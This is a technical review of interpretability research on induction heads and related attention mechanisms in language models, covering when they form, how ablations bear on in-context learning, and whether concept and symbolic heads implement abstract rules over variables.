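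In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reach a stronger conclusion about the previous-token head, which they call a copy head. They studied a single attention layer that has to output, at each position, the token before it. For a given number of training sequences, they calculated the most probable attention pattern, given how well it fits the data and a prior that favours small weights. With few sequences, the most probable pattern attends to all positions equally. If the layer uses ordinary softmax attention, the optimum jumps to attending to the previous position at about 300 sequences in their set-up. Networks they trained in the usual way jumped at the predicted point.

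Lavie and colleagues repeated the analysis for linear attention, which omits the softmax. The layer first learned to attend equally to all positions, and then the previous-token pattern gradually sharpened. They infer that with softmax attention, nobody could predict the jump by watching the model's performance.

That may be too pessimistic about real language models. The theory describes what happens as the amount of training data increases, whereas Olsson and colleagues watched single models change during training. It also covers only one-layer networks that see random, equally common tokens and receive the right answer for every position. Lavie and colleagues acknowledge that a two-layer model might change differently.

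### How predictable the moment is

In ordinary language models, the moment of formation depends heavily on the training settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on web text with different batch sizes ($B$, the number of texts per update) and context sizes ($C$, the number of tokens per text). They found that induction heads begin to form after about

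$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, it gives only about 390 updates, but they contain some 820 million tokens. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens therefore probably reflects the settings that Olsson and colleagues used, and we should not expect it in other models.

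The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed values in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the configurations with three random seeds each, induction heads formed at nearly the same point in training.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues found almost the opposite in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They examined the Pythia models, a public family with many saved training snapshots, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. One test gave the model the numbers from 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9. Models of the same size learned to do this at widely different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten models at each of the two largest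 sizes succeeded, and larger models succeeded earlier on average.

The two results may be compatible, because they measure different things. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the attention of the best induction head began to rise, while Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the right answer first became the model's top choice for one particular prompt. Aoyama and colleagues also saw accuracy rise slightly later than attention. The heads could begin to form at a consistent point in training but take varying amounts of time to outweigh other influences on the prediction. Three seeds are also too few to rule out occasional late runs.

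The number test is weaker than a test with a random string, because 9 also follows 8 in ordinary counting. But Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first snapshot that succeeded and put them into the snapshot before it, which had failed. This recovered most of the missing performance, although they left all the other weights unchanged. The patterns included those of a previous-token head and a head that attended to the token to be copied.

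Accurate copying over long distances can come much later than the phase change. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, gave a model with 162 million parameters 50 random strings in a row, repeated the first 12 tokens of one, and checked whether the model could complete it. Accuracy was still low after 10 billion training tokens and rose sharply at 15 billion, although the training loss had levelled off by about 5 billion. The improvement in in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues measured had stabilised even earlier, at around 1.85 billion.

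Lv and colleagues compare this sudden change to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data. The comparison is loose, as they partly concede, because the training loss measures prediction of ordinary text, not this copying task. They also found that induction heads formed first in shallow layers and later in deeper ones, so the circuit keeps developing after the first heads appear.

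### Which data produce induction heads

Induction heads appear only if the training data make earlier context useful for prediction. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to label handwritten characters. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the labels or find them in the preceding examples. To see which it had learned, they tested it on new characters with arbitrary labels.

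The models used the examples only if the data had two features. One was burstiness, meaning that a character tends to occur several times close together. The other was a large number of classes, each rare. Rare characters are hard to memorise, but if they occur in clusters, the answer is often nearby. Natural language has both features. An unusual surname might occur in only one document in a million, but 20 times in that document.

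In these experiments, most models learned either to memorise or to look back, but not both. Models did both only when the class frequencies followed Zipf's law, memorising the common characters and looking back for new ones. Under this law, the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on, which is roughly true of words in many languages. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, failed to learn from context on the same data, so the architecture also matters, which bears on whether the ability is innate.

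Aoyama and colleagues studied the effect of repetition in next-token prediction, which is closer to how language models learn. They distinguished how often a sequence A B … A occurs from how reliably B then follows. Induction heads formed on data where A B … A accounted for 10 per cent of positions and B followed 90 per cent of the time. They did not form when the two numbers were swapped, even though the data contained just as many completed repetitions. That makes sense, because a model that copied B in the second case would usually be wrong.

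Zipf's law mattered less here than in Chan and colleagues' experiments. When repetition was frequent and reliable, induction heads formed even if all tokens were equally common, as long as each token helped predict the next. Near the boundary, with repetition at a frequency of 10 per cent and a reliability of 30 per cent, heads formed only when the data followed Zipf's law and the tokens also fell into categories with similar behaviour, somewhat as nouns and verbs do.

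Longer contexts can help induction heads form by repeating more token pairs, or delay them by adding distractors. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed earlier when the training contexts were longer, and not at all when they had 16 tokens or fewer. In Muşat and Zucchet's lookup tasks, a longer context added only distractors, so the circuit formed later. In natural text, the extra repetition and the larger number of tokens per update seem to outweigh the extra difficulty.

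Zucchet and colleagues made the circuit form up to four times sooner by repeating the relevant item within the context. With too much repetition, though, the model could succeed by choosing the most frequent answer, and it then did badly on lists without repeats.

### When the ability fades

A model that has learned to use its context can later lose that ability. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on the kind of character data that had most favoured using the context in earlier experiments. They trained for up to 50 million steps, whereas the earlier experiments had stopped at 500,000. The models first learned to copy labels from the context, then gradually came to rely on memorised labels instead, while the training loss continued to fall.

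This was unexpected, because every training sequence contained the answer, so a model that looked back could already solve the task completely. Larger models were no less prone to the change. The ability faded more slowly with more classes. A Zipf distribution delayed the whole process, but a very skewed one prevented the ability from emerging. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the fading, at least at some strengths.

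These experiments measured behaviour and did not track individual induction heads, and they used data in which memorisation could eventually replace looking back. Ordinary text offers less scope for that, because a model cannot have memorised the surname of a character an author has just invented. That may be why the in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues' language models did not decline, but stayed at about 0.4 nats until training ended.

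## How much induction heads contribute to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large language models. Later experiments largely support this for one meaning of in-context learning but are evidence against it for another.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token because this measure does not depend on a particular set of tasks, though they conceded that it cannot isolate a particular ability either. Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which is picking up a task from worked examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) call the fall in loss the "token-loss difference" in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* to distinguish it from few-shot learning.

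A model can easily do well on one of the two measures and poorly on the other. Names and phrases recur in a long text, so a model that merely repeats them will predict late tokens better. But copying is not enough to complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", because the answer, "Cairo", does not appear in the prompt.

### The hypothesis and its original evidence

The hypothesis covers more than literal copying, because some induction heads in a large model also matched items that were only similar. Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence for it:

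| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The best causal evidence comes from ablation, which means disabling a component to see what the model can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads from their small models and measured the token-loss difference again. In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of this difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The team did not run ablations on their full-size models.

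MLP layers make ablations harder to interpret. In an attention-only model, in-context learning is essentially a sum of contributions from different heads, but an MLP layer can combine the outputs of several heads, so the damage from removing one head no longer measures that head's contribution. For example, in tests on small open models in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), disabling the MLP layer that accompanies the strongest induction head affected copying about as much as disabling the head, or more.

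Olsson and colleagues worried that other mechanisms form along with induction heads during the phase change. This concern applies most to large models, which have more heads and so more room for other mechanisms that might together contribute more than induction heads do. The mechanism behind in-context learning may also change after the phase change, even though the difference in loss between early and late tokens stays constant. The model keeps getting better at predicting the 50th token, and predicting later tokens 0.4 nats better than that may require something new. Olsson and colleagues therefore thought their case was stronger for the phase change itself than for the end of training.

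### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated heads in two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured few-shot accuracy. They ranked the heads by how well they matched prefixes in repeated random strings, then disabled the top 1 or 3 per cent, which is about 10 or 30 heads in Llama-3-8B. They disabled each head by replacing its output with its average output on ordinary text, so that it carried no information about the current prompt. As a control, they disabled the same number of random heads in the same layers.

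Some of the tasks used patterns that the models were unlikely to know from training. In one, the label "Foo" meant that a string of letters repeated itself, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" meant that it did not. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" a piece of furniture followed by a profession. A harder version had four labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50 with two labels and 25 with four:

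| Model and task | All heads working | Without top 1% of induction heads | Without 1% at random | Without top 3% of induction heads | Without 3% at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs with two labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
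| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much giving a model ten examples, rather than none, improved its accuracy on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, disabling 1 per cent of its heads removed 63.8 per cent of this improvement if they were induction heads, but only 11.8 per cent if they were random. Without its top induction heads, the model did worse on a sentiment test with ten examples than with none. The difference was not clear on every task. In hate speech detection, for instance, disabling 1 per cent of Llama-3-8B's heads was not clearly worse when they were induction heads than when they were random.

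Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads working but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed a similar token earlier. For example, the colon at the end of the prompt could no longer attend to the labels that came after earlier colons. In Llama-3-8B this usually hurt performance nearly as much as disabling the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it hurt performance more. They conclude that the heads depend on this attention pattern. That seems right, but the test cannot show that the heads copy the labels, because blocking attention to the labels would disrupt any head that uses them, whether or not it copies them.

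In all these tasks, the answer normally appears in the prompt. A model can get them right by finding a similar example and copying its label, which is close to what an induction head does. So the results are good evidence that induction heads help large models choose among given labels, but weaker evidence about tasks where the answer isn't in the prompt, such as naming the capital of Egypt. Crosbie and Shutova note that ablating one mechanism cannot rule out others.

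### Heads that encode the task

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes another mechanism. Some heads seem to represent the task that the examples illustrate, such as "give the antonym" or "give the capital". Researchers call them function-vector heads because the sum of their outputs is a vector that can make a model perform the task without useful examples.

To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt first recorded a head's average output $\bar{a}^t$ over many prompts for a task $t$. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that a prompt might pair Greece with Beijing, and replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ with the average from the intact prompts. The head's score is the resulting change in the model's output for the right answer $y$:

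$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

A high score means that the head's average output gives the rest of the model information about the task. That information cannot include the answer to the particular question, because the output is averaged over many different questions.

Function-vector heads resemble induction heads in some ways. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that the most influential heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as we would expect induction heads to do, but only some of them also match prefixes in random strings. In the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt examined, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score hardly overlapped with the top 2 per cent by function-vector score, and in seven models they did not overlap at all. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to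 95 per cent of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores.

Because of this correlation, disabling many induction heads would also disable some function-vector heads, which could make the results of an ablation study misleading. Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled between 1 and 20 per cent of heads by induction score while sparing the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

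In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads in this way did about as little damage as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads did far more, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally. However, in models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than disabling function-vector heads did, although this gap narrowed in larger models.

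Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies attributed to induction heads effects that came from both kinds of head. The choice of tasks probably matters too, since the prompt contained the labels in Crosbie and Shutova's tasks but generally doesn't contain the answer in Yin and Steinhardt's.

We should also be careful about concluding that a group of heads does little because removing it has a small effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that the five heads identified as induction heads in one model accounted for only 60.8 per cent of its improvement on repeated random strings. A larger group containing them accounted for nearly all of it, although the other heads in the group did almost nothing individually. Removing the most obvious induction heads may therefore leave much of the copying intact. This is unlikely to explain all of Yin and Steinhardt's result,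 because they removed up to a fifth of all heads.

Heads can also have opposing effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave models pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule. In Pythia-410M, on one set of rules, removing the heads that supported the right label reduced its advantage over the wrong one by 0.25 nats. Removing the heads that suppressed the right label increased that advantage by 0.29 nats and raised accuracy from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent. Removing both groups changed almost nothing.

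Yin and Steinhardt's main contrast also appears in newer models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary model of 3 billion parameters with two unusual designs. One started with four layers and grew by duplicating them, and the other used some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more. But when Kapl and colleagues removed a larger share of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the two unusual models than in the ordinary one, so how much a model relies on induction heads depends partly on how its layers are created or reused.

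### Whether one kind of head grows out of the other

Few-shot learning might need induction heads during training even if it does not need them in a finished model. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through eight snapshots of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined, but they found none that changed in the other direction.

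Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about why some induction heads seem to become function-vector heads. Induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, which replace them because they work better. Or the heads that seem to change may perform both functions, and their induction scores may fall as their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first conjecture because function-vector heads without notable induction scores also matter a great deal to few-shot accuracy. But it does not explain why some of these heads never had high induction scores.

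Snapshots of ordinary training cannot show whether the induction stage is necessary. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) by changing what the model learned from. Their method, Hapax, is named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, but excluded from the loss every token that a model could have predicted by literal induction. If a pair of adjacent tokens had already occurred in the context, they excluded the second token of the repeated pair, which removed 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the loss. The model could still read the excluded tokens and use them to predict later ones. They compared this model with an ordinary one, trained with the loss on every token.

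The method actively discourages copying. If "Mrs Dursley" occurs twice, the second "Dursley" does not count in training, but if "Mrs Potter" follows "Mrs Dursley", "Potter" does. Training therefore never rewards the model for a successful copy of this sort but still penalises it for copying wrongly.

The Hapax model was much worse at copying than the ordinary model. At the end of training, its accuracy on repeated random strings was 66 per cent lower. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model completed 93.7 per cent of the strings and the Hapax model 13.3 per cent. A third model, with the same number of tokens excluded at random, completed 93.5 per cent, so the amount of excluded text does not explain the difference.

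Accuracy also fell sharply on tasks whose answers appear in the prompt. It dropped from 95.6 per cent in the ordinary model to 17.1 per cent in the Hapax model for picking the first of five words, and from 72.0 to 19.9 per cent for picking out a person's name from a text.

Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks that normally require the model to supply the answer itself, with five examples per prompt. In some of these tasks, the right answer can still turn up in the examples by chance, because there are few possible answers. They therefore repeated the tests with examples that never had the same answer as the question. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

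| Type of task | Ordinary model | Hapax model | Ordinary model, answer kept out of examples | Hapax model, answer kept out of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or counting letters (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings, such as plurals (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge, such as capitals (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
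| Classifying or answering questions about passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The last two columns make the Hapax model look better than it is. When a review can only be positive or negative, excluding the right answer from the examples leaves all five with the wrong label, so a model that copies labels is bound to fail. The fairest comparison is on word forms and translation, where answers seldom repeat and excluding them made almost no difference. The Hapax model did better on both, although neither model could translate much.

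The results for whole passages fit Crosbie and Shutova's findings. With ordinary prompts, the Hapax model did far worse at assigning labels such as "positive", which a model can copy from the examples.

Şahin and colleagues also measured the token-loss difference. It rose suddenly in the ordinary model but not in the Hapax model, where it got worse over training. When they counted only tokens that a model could not predict by literal induction, the sudden rise disappeared from the ordinary model, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The sudden rise that Olsson and colleagues observed was therefore probably mostly an improvement in copying.

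Only one head in the Hapax model had a prefix-matching score above 80 per cent, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. Six of the Hapax model's ten best prefix-matching heads made the token to be copied less likely, compared with two of the ten best in the ordinary model. Function-vector heads still formed in the Hapax model and mattered for its few-shot accuracy, which counts against the view that they can only develop out of a large set of working induction heads.

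The Hapax model still had one strong induction head, so Şahin and colleagues trained a stricter version that also excluded near-repetitions, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This removed more than half the tokens from the loss and reduced average accuracy with ordinary prompts to 10.9 per cent. The stricter model could hardly copy random strings at all, but it named capitals about as well as the ordinary model (29.1 against 29.6 per cent). These models are small and score low on many tasks, and harder kinds of few-shot learning might develop differently. However, two models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, with the Hapax model slightly ahead on ordinary prompts.

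The opposite experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) encouraged copying by mixing strings of 20 random tokens, each string repeated once, into the training text. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. On standard benchmarks, the best billion-parameter model trained on the mixture scored 24.3 per cent, against 24.2 for a model trained only on natural text. Removing the top 2 per cent of induction heads from each layer hurt the models trained only on natural text most. Sabry and Belz infer that the extra heads were largely redundant.

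### What a narrow role means for the question of rules

Models depend on the induction circuit to repeat unfamiliar strings exactly, and for much of the improvement in their predictions as a text goes on. The circuit also seems to help a model choose among the labels given in its examples. In ordinary training, some of the circuit's heads may later come to encode tasks, but heads that encode tasks can also form with very little copying. Larger models seem to make little or no use of induction heads when they recall a capital or form a plural from a few examples.

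This is a much smaller role than Olsson and colleagues proposed, but a rule of narrow use may still be a rule. Inferring P from "P and Q" is only a small part of human reasoning, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's classical machine applies that inference to any P. Their dispute is about whether the operation treats all its possible inputs alike, and ablations that measure how much the operation contributes to a model's performance cannot settle that.

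The tasks a model can do without the induction circuit are often ones where a rule over variables would be useless. If we replace "Egypt" with "Peru" in the prompt about capitals, the answer has to change to "Lima", and a model can't produce that with a rule that ignores which country it was given. It needs stored knowledge about particular countries. We would therefore learn little about how a model names capitals from evidence that one of its induction heads follows a rule over variables, and equally little about the head from the model's mistakes about capitals.

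## Heads that continue meanings and abstract patterns

Literal induction heads match and continue tokens, but a head could use the same scheme with meanings or abstract patterns. It might find the next word in a list and pass on its meaning so that the model can translate it, or find the matching point in an earlier example and continue the current example in the same way. Large models contain heads that seem to do each of these things, and most of them are not literal induction heads. To judge whether any of them follows a rule over variables, we need to know what can change in the input without changing how the head works.

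### Copying a word instead of its tokens

Models often split a word into several tokens. For example, "waxwing" might become "w", "ax" and "wing". A literal induction head can copy these one at a time, but it cannot translate "pommes de terre" as "potatoes" this way, because their tokens do not correspond. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, argue that models have a second route for copying, which carries the meaning of a whole word. They call the heads on this route concept induction heads, and the literal ones token induction heads.

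The idea comes from research on reading. Psychologists distinguish a route that turns letters into sounds from one that goes directly from a written word to its meaning. Some people with brain injuries seem to have lost the first route. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school".

To find concept induction heads, Feucht and colleagues gave models a string of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", then the same string again. They recorded each head's output at the end of the second string, where the model is about to begin the word, and put it into another prompt that had nothing to copy. They then supplied the word's first token, "w", and measured how much more probable the second, "ax", had become. A head that carries the whole word should make "ax" more probable, while one that carries only the next token should have no effect on it. To find token induction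 heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the first of them.

A head could also pass the first test by copying several tokens at a time, whether or not they form a word. But when random tokens replaced the word, the largest effect on the second token was at most a third as large as with real words. The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. If the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token induction heads attend to "window" and concept induction heads to "ane". Earlier research suggests that models store the meaning of a word at its last token.

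The two scores did not correlate, and few heads ranked near the top on both. But some heads attend to both places, and Feucht and colleagues suggest these may simply copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word.

### What each ablation breaks

Feucht and colleagues then disabled each kind of head in turn. They gave the models a list of ten words followed by the beginning of a second list, which contained the same words in translation, for example, or their synonyms. The table summarises the results for Llama-2-7b:

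| Second list | Without concept induction heads | Without token induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| The same English words | Little change | Little change |
| The same words in capitals | Little change | Little change |
| The same strings of random tokens | Little change | Copying fails |

This is good evidence for two routes, because each ablation impairs tasks that the other leaves intact. If the ablations had only caused general damage, we would expect both to impair the same tasks. Either route can copy ordinary English words, so disabling one has little effect on that task. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, but the effect of disabling token induction heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, perhaps because token induction heads can help translate them.

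With 32 of its token induction heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and moved other phrases around. Llama-3-8b, copying a few lines of code, replaced a loop with a more compact equivalent expression.

In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues took the output of the concept induction heads from a prompt that asked the model to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They inserted it into the model's run on a second prompt, which asked for a different word to be translated from Japanese into Chinese, and the model produced the Chinese word for "child". When they transferred the output of function-vector heads between translation prompts, the model kept the meaning of the word but changed the output language. Concept induction heads thus seem to carry the meaning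 of the word to produce, while function-vector heads seem to carry the task to perform on it.

Concept induction heads are more general than literal ones in that they can carry a word's meaning into a different language and spelling. But they need a word whose meaning the model has learned, which rules out random strings. Even if they worked for every familiar word, the rule would cover a much narrower class than "any A and B". The scores are averages over about a thousand names and other terms, so we cannot tell from them whether the heads carry all familiar words equally well.

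### Continuing a pattern of arbitrary tokens

A model cannot rely on word meanings to complete a pattern of random tokens. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1 70B problems such as "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest", "ks ixe …", with a separator between the items. This pattern is ABA: the third item repeats the first, so the answer is "ks". Other problems used the pattern ABB, in which the third item repeats the second. Psychologists have used both patterns to test whether infants learn rules. After two examples, the model answered correctly 95 per cent of the time.

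A literal induction head cannot solve these problems, because "ixe" has not occurred before and so nothing has followed it. Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves them in three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, work at the third item of each example. At the second "iac", such a head attends to the first "iac" because the two match, but it copies the place of that token within the example and not its identity. The result serves as a label, which we can call A. In an ABB example, the head attends to the second item, and the label is B.
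2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third items of the earlier examples and read their labels. Both are A, so the heads predict A.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, look for the token that plays the part of A in the unfinished example, and copy it. This gives "ks".

The second stage resembles literal induction. Its closest analogue to a literal induction head would match on the preceding label, as a literal head matches on the preceding token. Yang and colleagues tested this with longer patterns, such as AABA and ABCB, and found that the heads' queries and keys mostly reflected an item's position within its example. Position is useful for a pattern like AABA, where A is followed first by A and then by B. But using it also means the heads rely on examples with a regular layout, in which the third item of one corresponds to the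 third item of the next.

### Telling labels from tokens

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues used causal mediation analysis. They copied a component's activity from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as their account predicted. It works because the prompts separate the rule from the answer:

| Prompt | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Rule | Answer |
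|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe … | ABA | ks |
| 2 | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks … | ABB | ks |
| 3 | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks … | ABA | ixe |

Prompts 1 and 2 have the same answer but different rules. If a head carries the token "ks", copying its output from prompt 2 into prompt 1 should change nothing. If it carries a label, the model should now treat prompt 1 as an ABB problem and answer "ixe". Prompts 1 and 3 have the same rule but different answers, so copying from prompt 3 should matter only if the head carries a token. The score for each head is

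$$s = (\ell^*_{\text{new}} - \ell^*_{\text{old}}) - (\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

where $\ell$ stands for the logits of the new and old answers before the intervention and $\ell^*$ for the logits after it.

Changing the rule had an effect in early layers at the third items of the examples, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Changing the tokens had its effect in later layers. The three stages require this order. A fairly small number of heads produced the effects.

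Yang and colleagues also disabled the heads of each kind, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they disabled random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost every head in the model to get the same result.

They also looked for the three kinds of head in 12 other models. The Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models all had them and solved nearly all the problems after ten examples. The older GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads.

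A head's symbolic induction score correlated strongly with its function-vector score (0.86) but almost not at all with its prefix-matching score (0.11). The heads that encode this task are therefore largely the ones that predict a label. The task is just to repeat the item in a certain role, so this result gives a more specific idea of what encoding a task might involve.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested this connection by intervening on a smaller model, Gemma 2-2B. Without any examples, the model gave the ABA answer 1 per cent of the time. Adding a strongly amplified function vector for the ABA rule raised this to 86 per cent. With the retrieval heads disabled, the same vector produced the ABA answer only 13 per cent of the time, because it supplied the rule but the retrieval heads still had to find the token.

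### How abstract the labels are

Yang and colleagues call the mechanism symbolic for two reasons. The first is indirection, meaning that a label refers to a token stored elsewhere, as a pointer in a computer program refers to a location in memory. Wessel's experiment supports this, because the same vector led to different tokens in different prompts. The second is invariance, meaning that the label A is the same whichever token plays that role.

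The evidence for invariance is less clear. Yang and colleagues found that the outputs of symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads mainly reflected the label, but were also more alike when the prompts involved the same token. In a classical program, a label would not vary with the token. The researchers argue that part of the vector may still represent the label independently of the token. To test this, they trained a decoder to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens, and it was over 98 per cent accurate on a completely different set.

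That reply shows that the vector contains the information in a general form, but not that later heads use only that part of the vector. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues conceded that the model probably implements "an approximate version of these computations". They pointed out that human reasoning also depends on content, so people may be approximate symbol processors too. Even if so, that does not make the model's labels more invariant.

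Wessel tests this more directly. She transferred the output of the symbolic induction heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with only one, where the two prompts either shared tokens or did not. In Llama 3.1-8B, sharing tokens made almost no difference. Accuracy on ABA problems rose to 83 per cent either way, and on ABB problems to 83 per cent with shared tokens and 81 per cent without. But on ABA problems in Gemma 2-2B, the transfer without shared tokens had only 69 per cent of the effect it had with them, and in Qwen 3-4B only 52 per cent. The labels in these two models apparently include some information about the particular tokens, which later stages use.

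The models make mistakes that a program following the rule would not. These mistakes would count against a rule over variables only if they came from handling some tokens badly, rather than from not having settled on the right rule. Gemma 2-2B solved 17 per cent of ABA problems after one example and 99 per cent after ten. The tokens came from the same list each time, so most of the early mistakes must have been about the rule. We cannot tell whether the few remaining mistakes involve particular tokens. Both studies used only English tokens, which leaves out the strangest items in the vocabulary.

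### When training produces token-based solutions

A model can solve such problems almost perfectly without abstract labels. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB problems. In some training sets, certain tokens appeared only in role A and others only in role B, so a model could learn which role each token usually plays.

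Li and Webb tested whether a model had learned a general label by replacing the average vector for one rule with that for the other at the third item, and recording how often the answer changed to match. With a small vocabulary, it changed 98 per cent of the time when no tokens had fixed roles in training, but almost never when all of them did. Accuracy on new problems of the familiar kind was close to perfect throughout. It fell only when Li and Webb reversed the roles, so that tokens seen only as A now appeared as B. Models with fixed roles and a small vocabulary failed this test, but models with a vocabulary of 10,000 passed it even if every token had a fixed role in training.

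A varied training set therefore seems to favour abstract labels, probably because it makes learning about each token separately harder. Even without fixed roles, models with a vocabulary of 50 tokens at first solved the problems without general labels, and developed such labels only after much longer training.

These small models had symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. Instead, they gradually rotated the vector at the end of the prompt until the right token could affect the output. Passing the label-swapping test is evidence that a network uses a general label, but not that it uses the three stages found in large language models, because a network with no attention also passed.

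### Dependence on the task and its format

Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in two other tasks, one using strings of letters, such as "i j k" becoming "i j l", and the other using pairs of synonyms or antonyms. But the heads involved in the word pairs were largely different, and some of their scores correlated negatively with those from the other tasks. The models do not seem to have a single set of heads that handles every kind of variable. The word pairs also require stored knowledge about particular words, as naming capitals does.

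Function vectors also depend on the format of the prompt. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared the vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, across prompt formats. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions. In one test, Llama-3.1 70B had to complete an open-ended prompt containing "salty". An antonym vector from English open-ended questions made "sweet" much more likely, while one from multiple-choice questions mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket.

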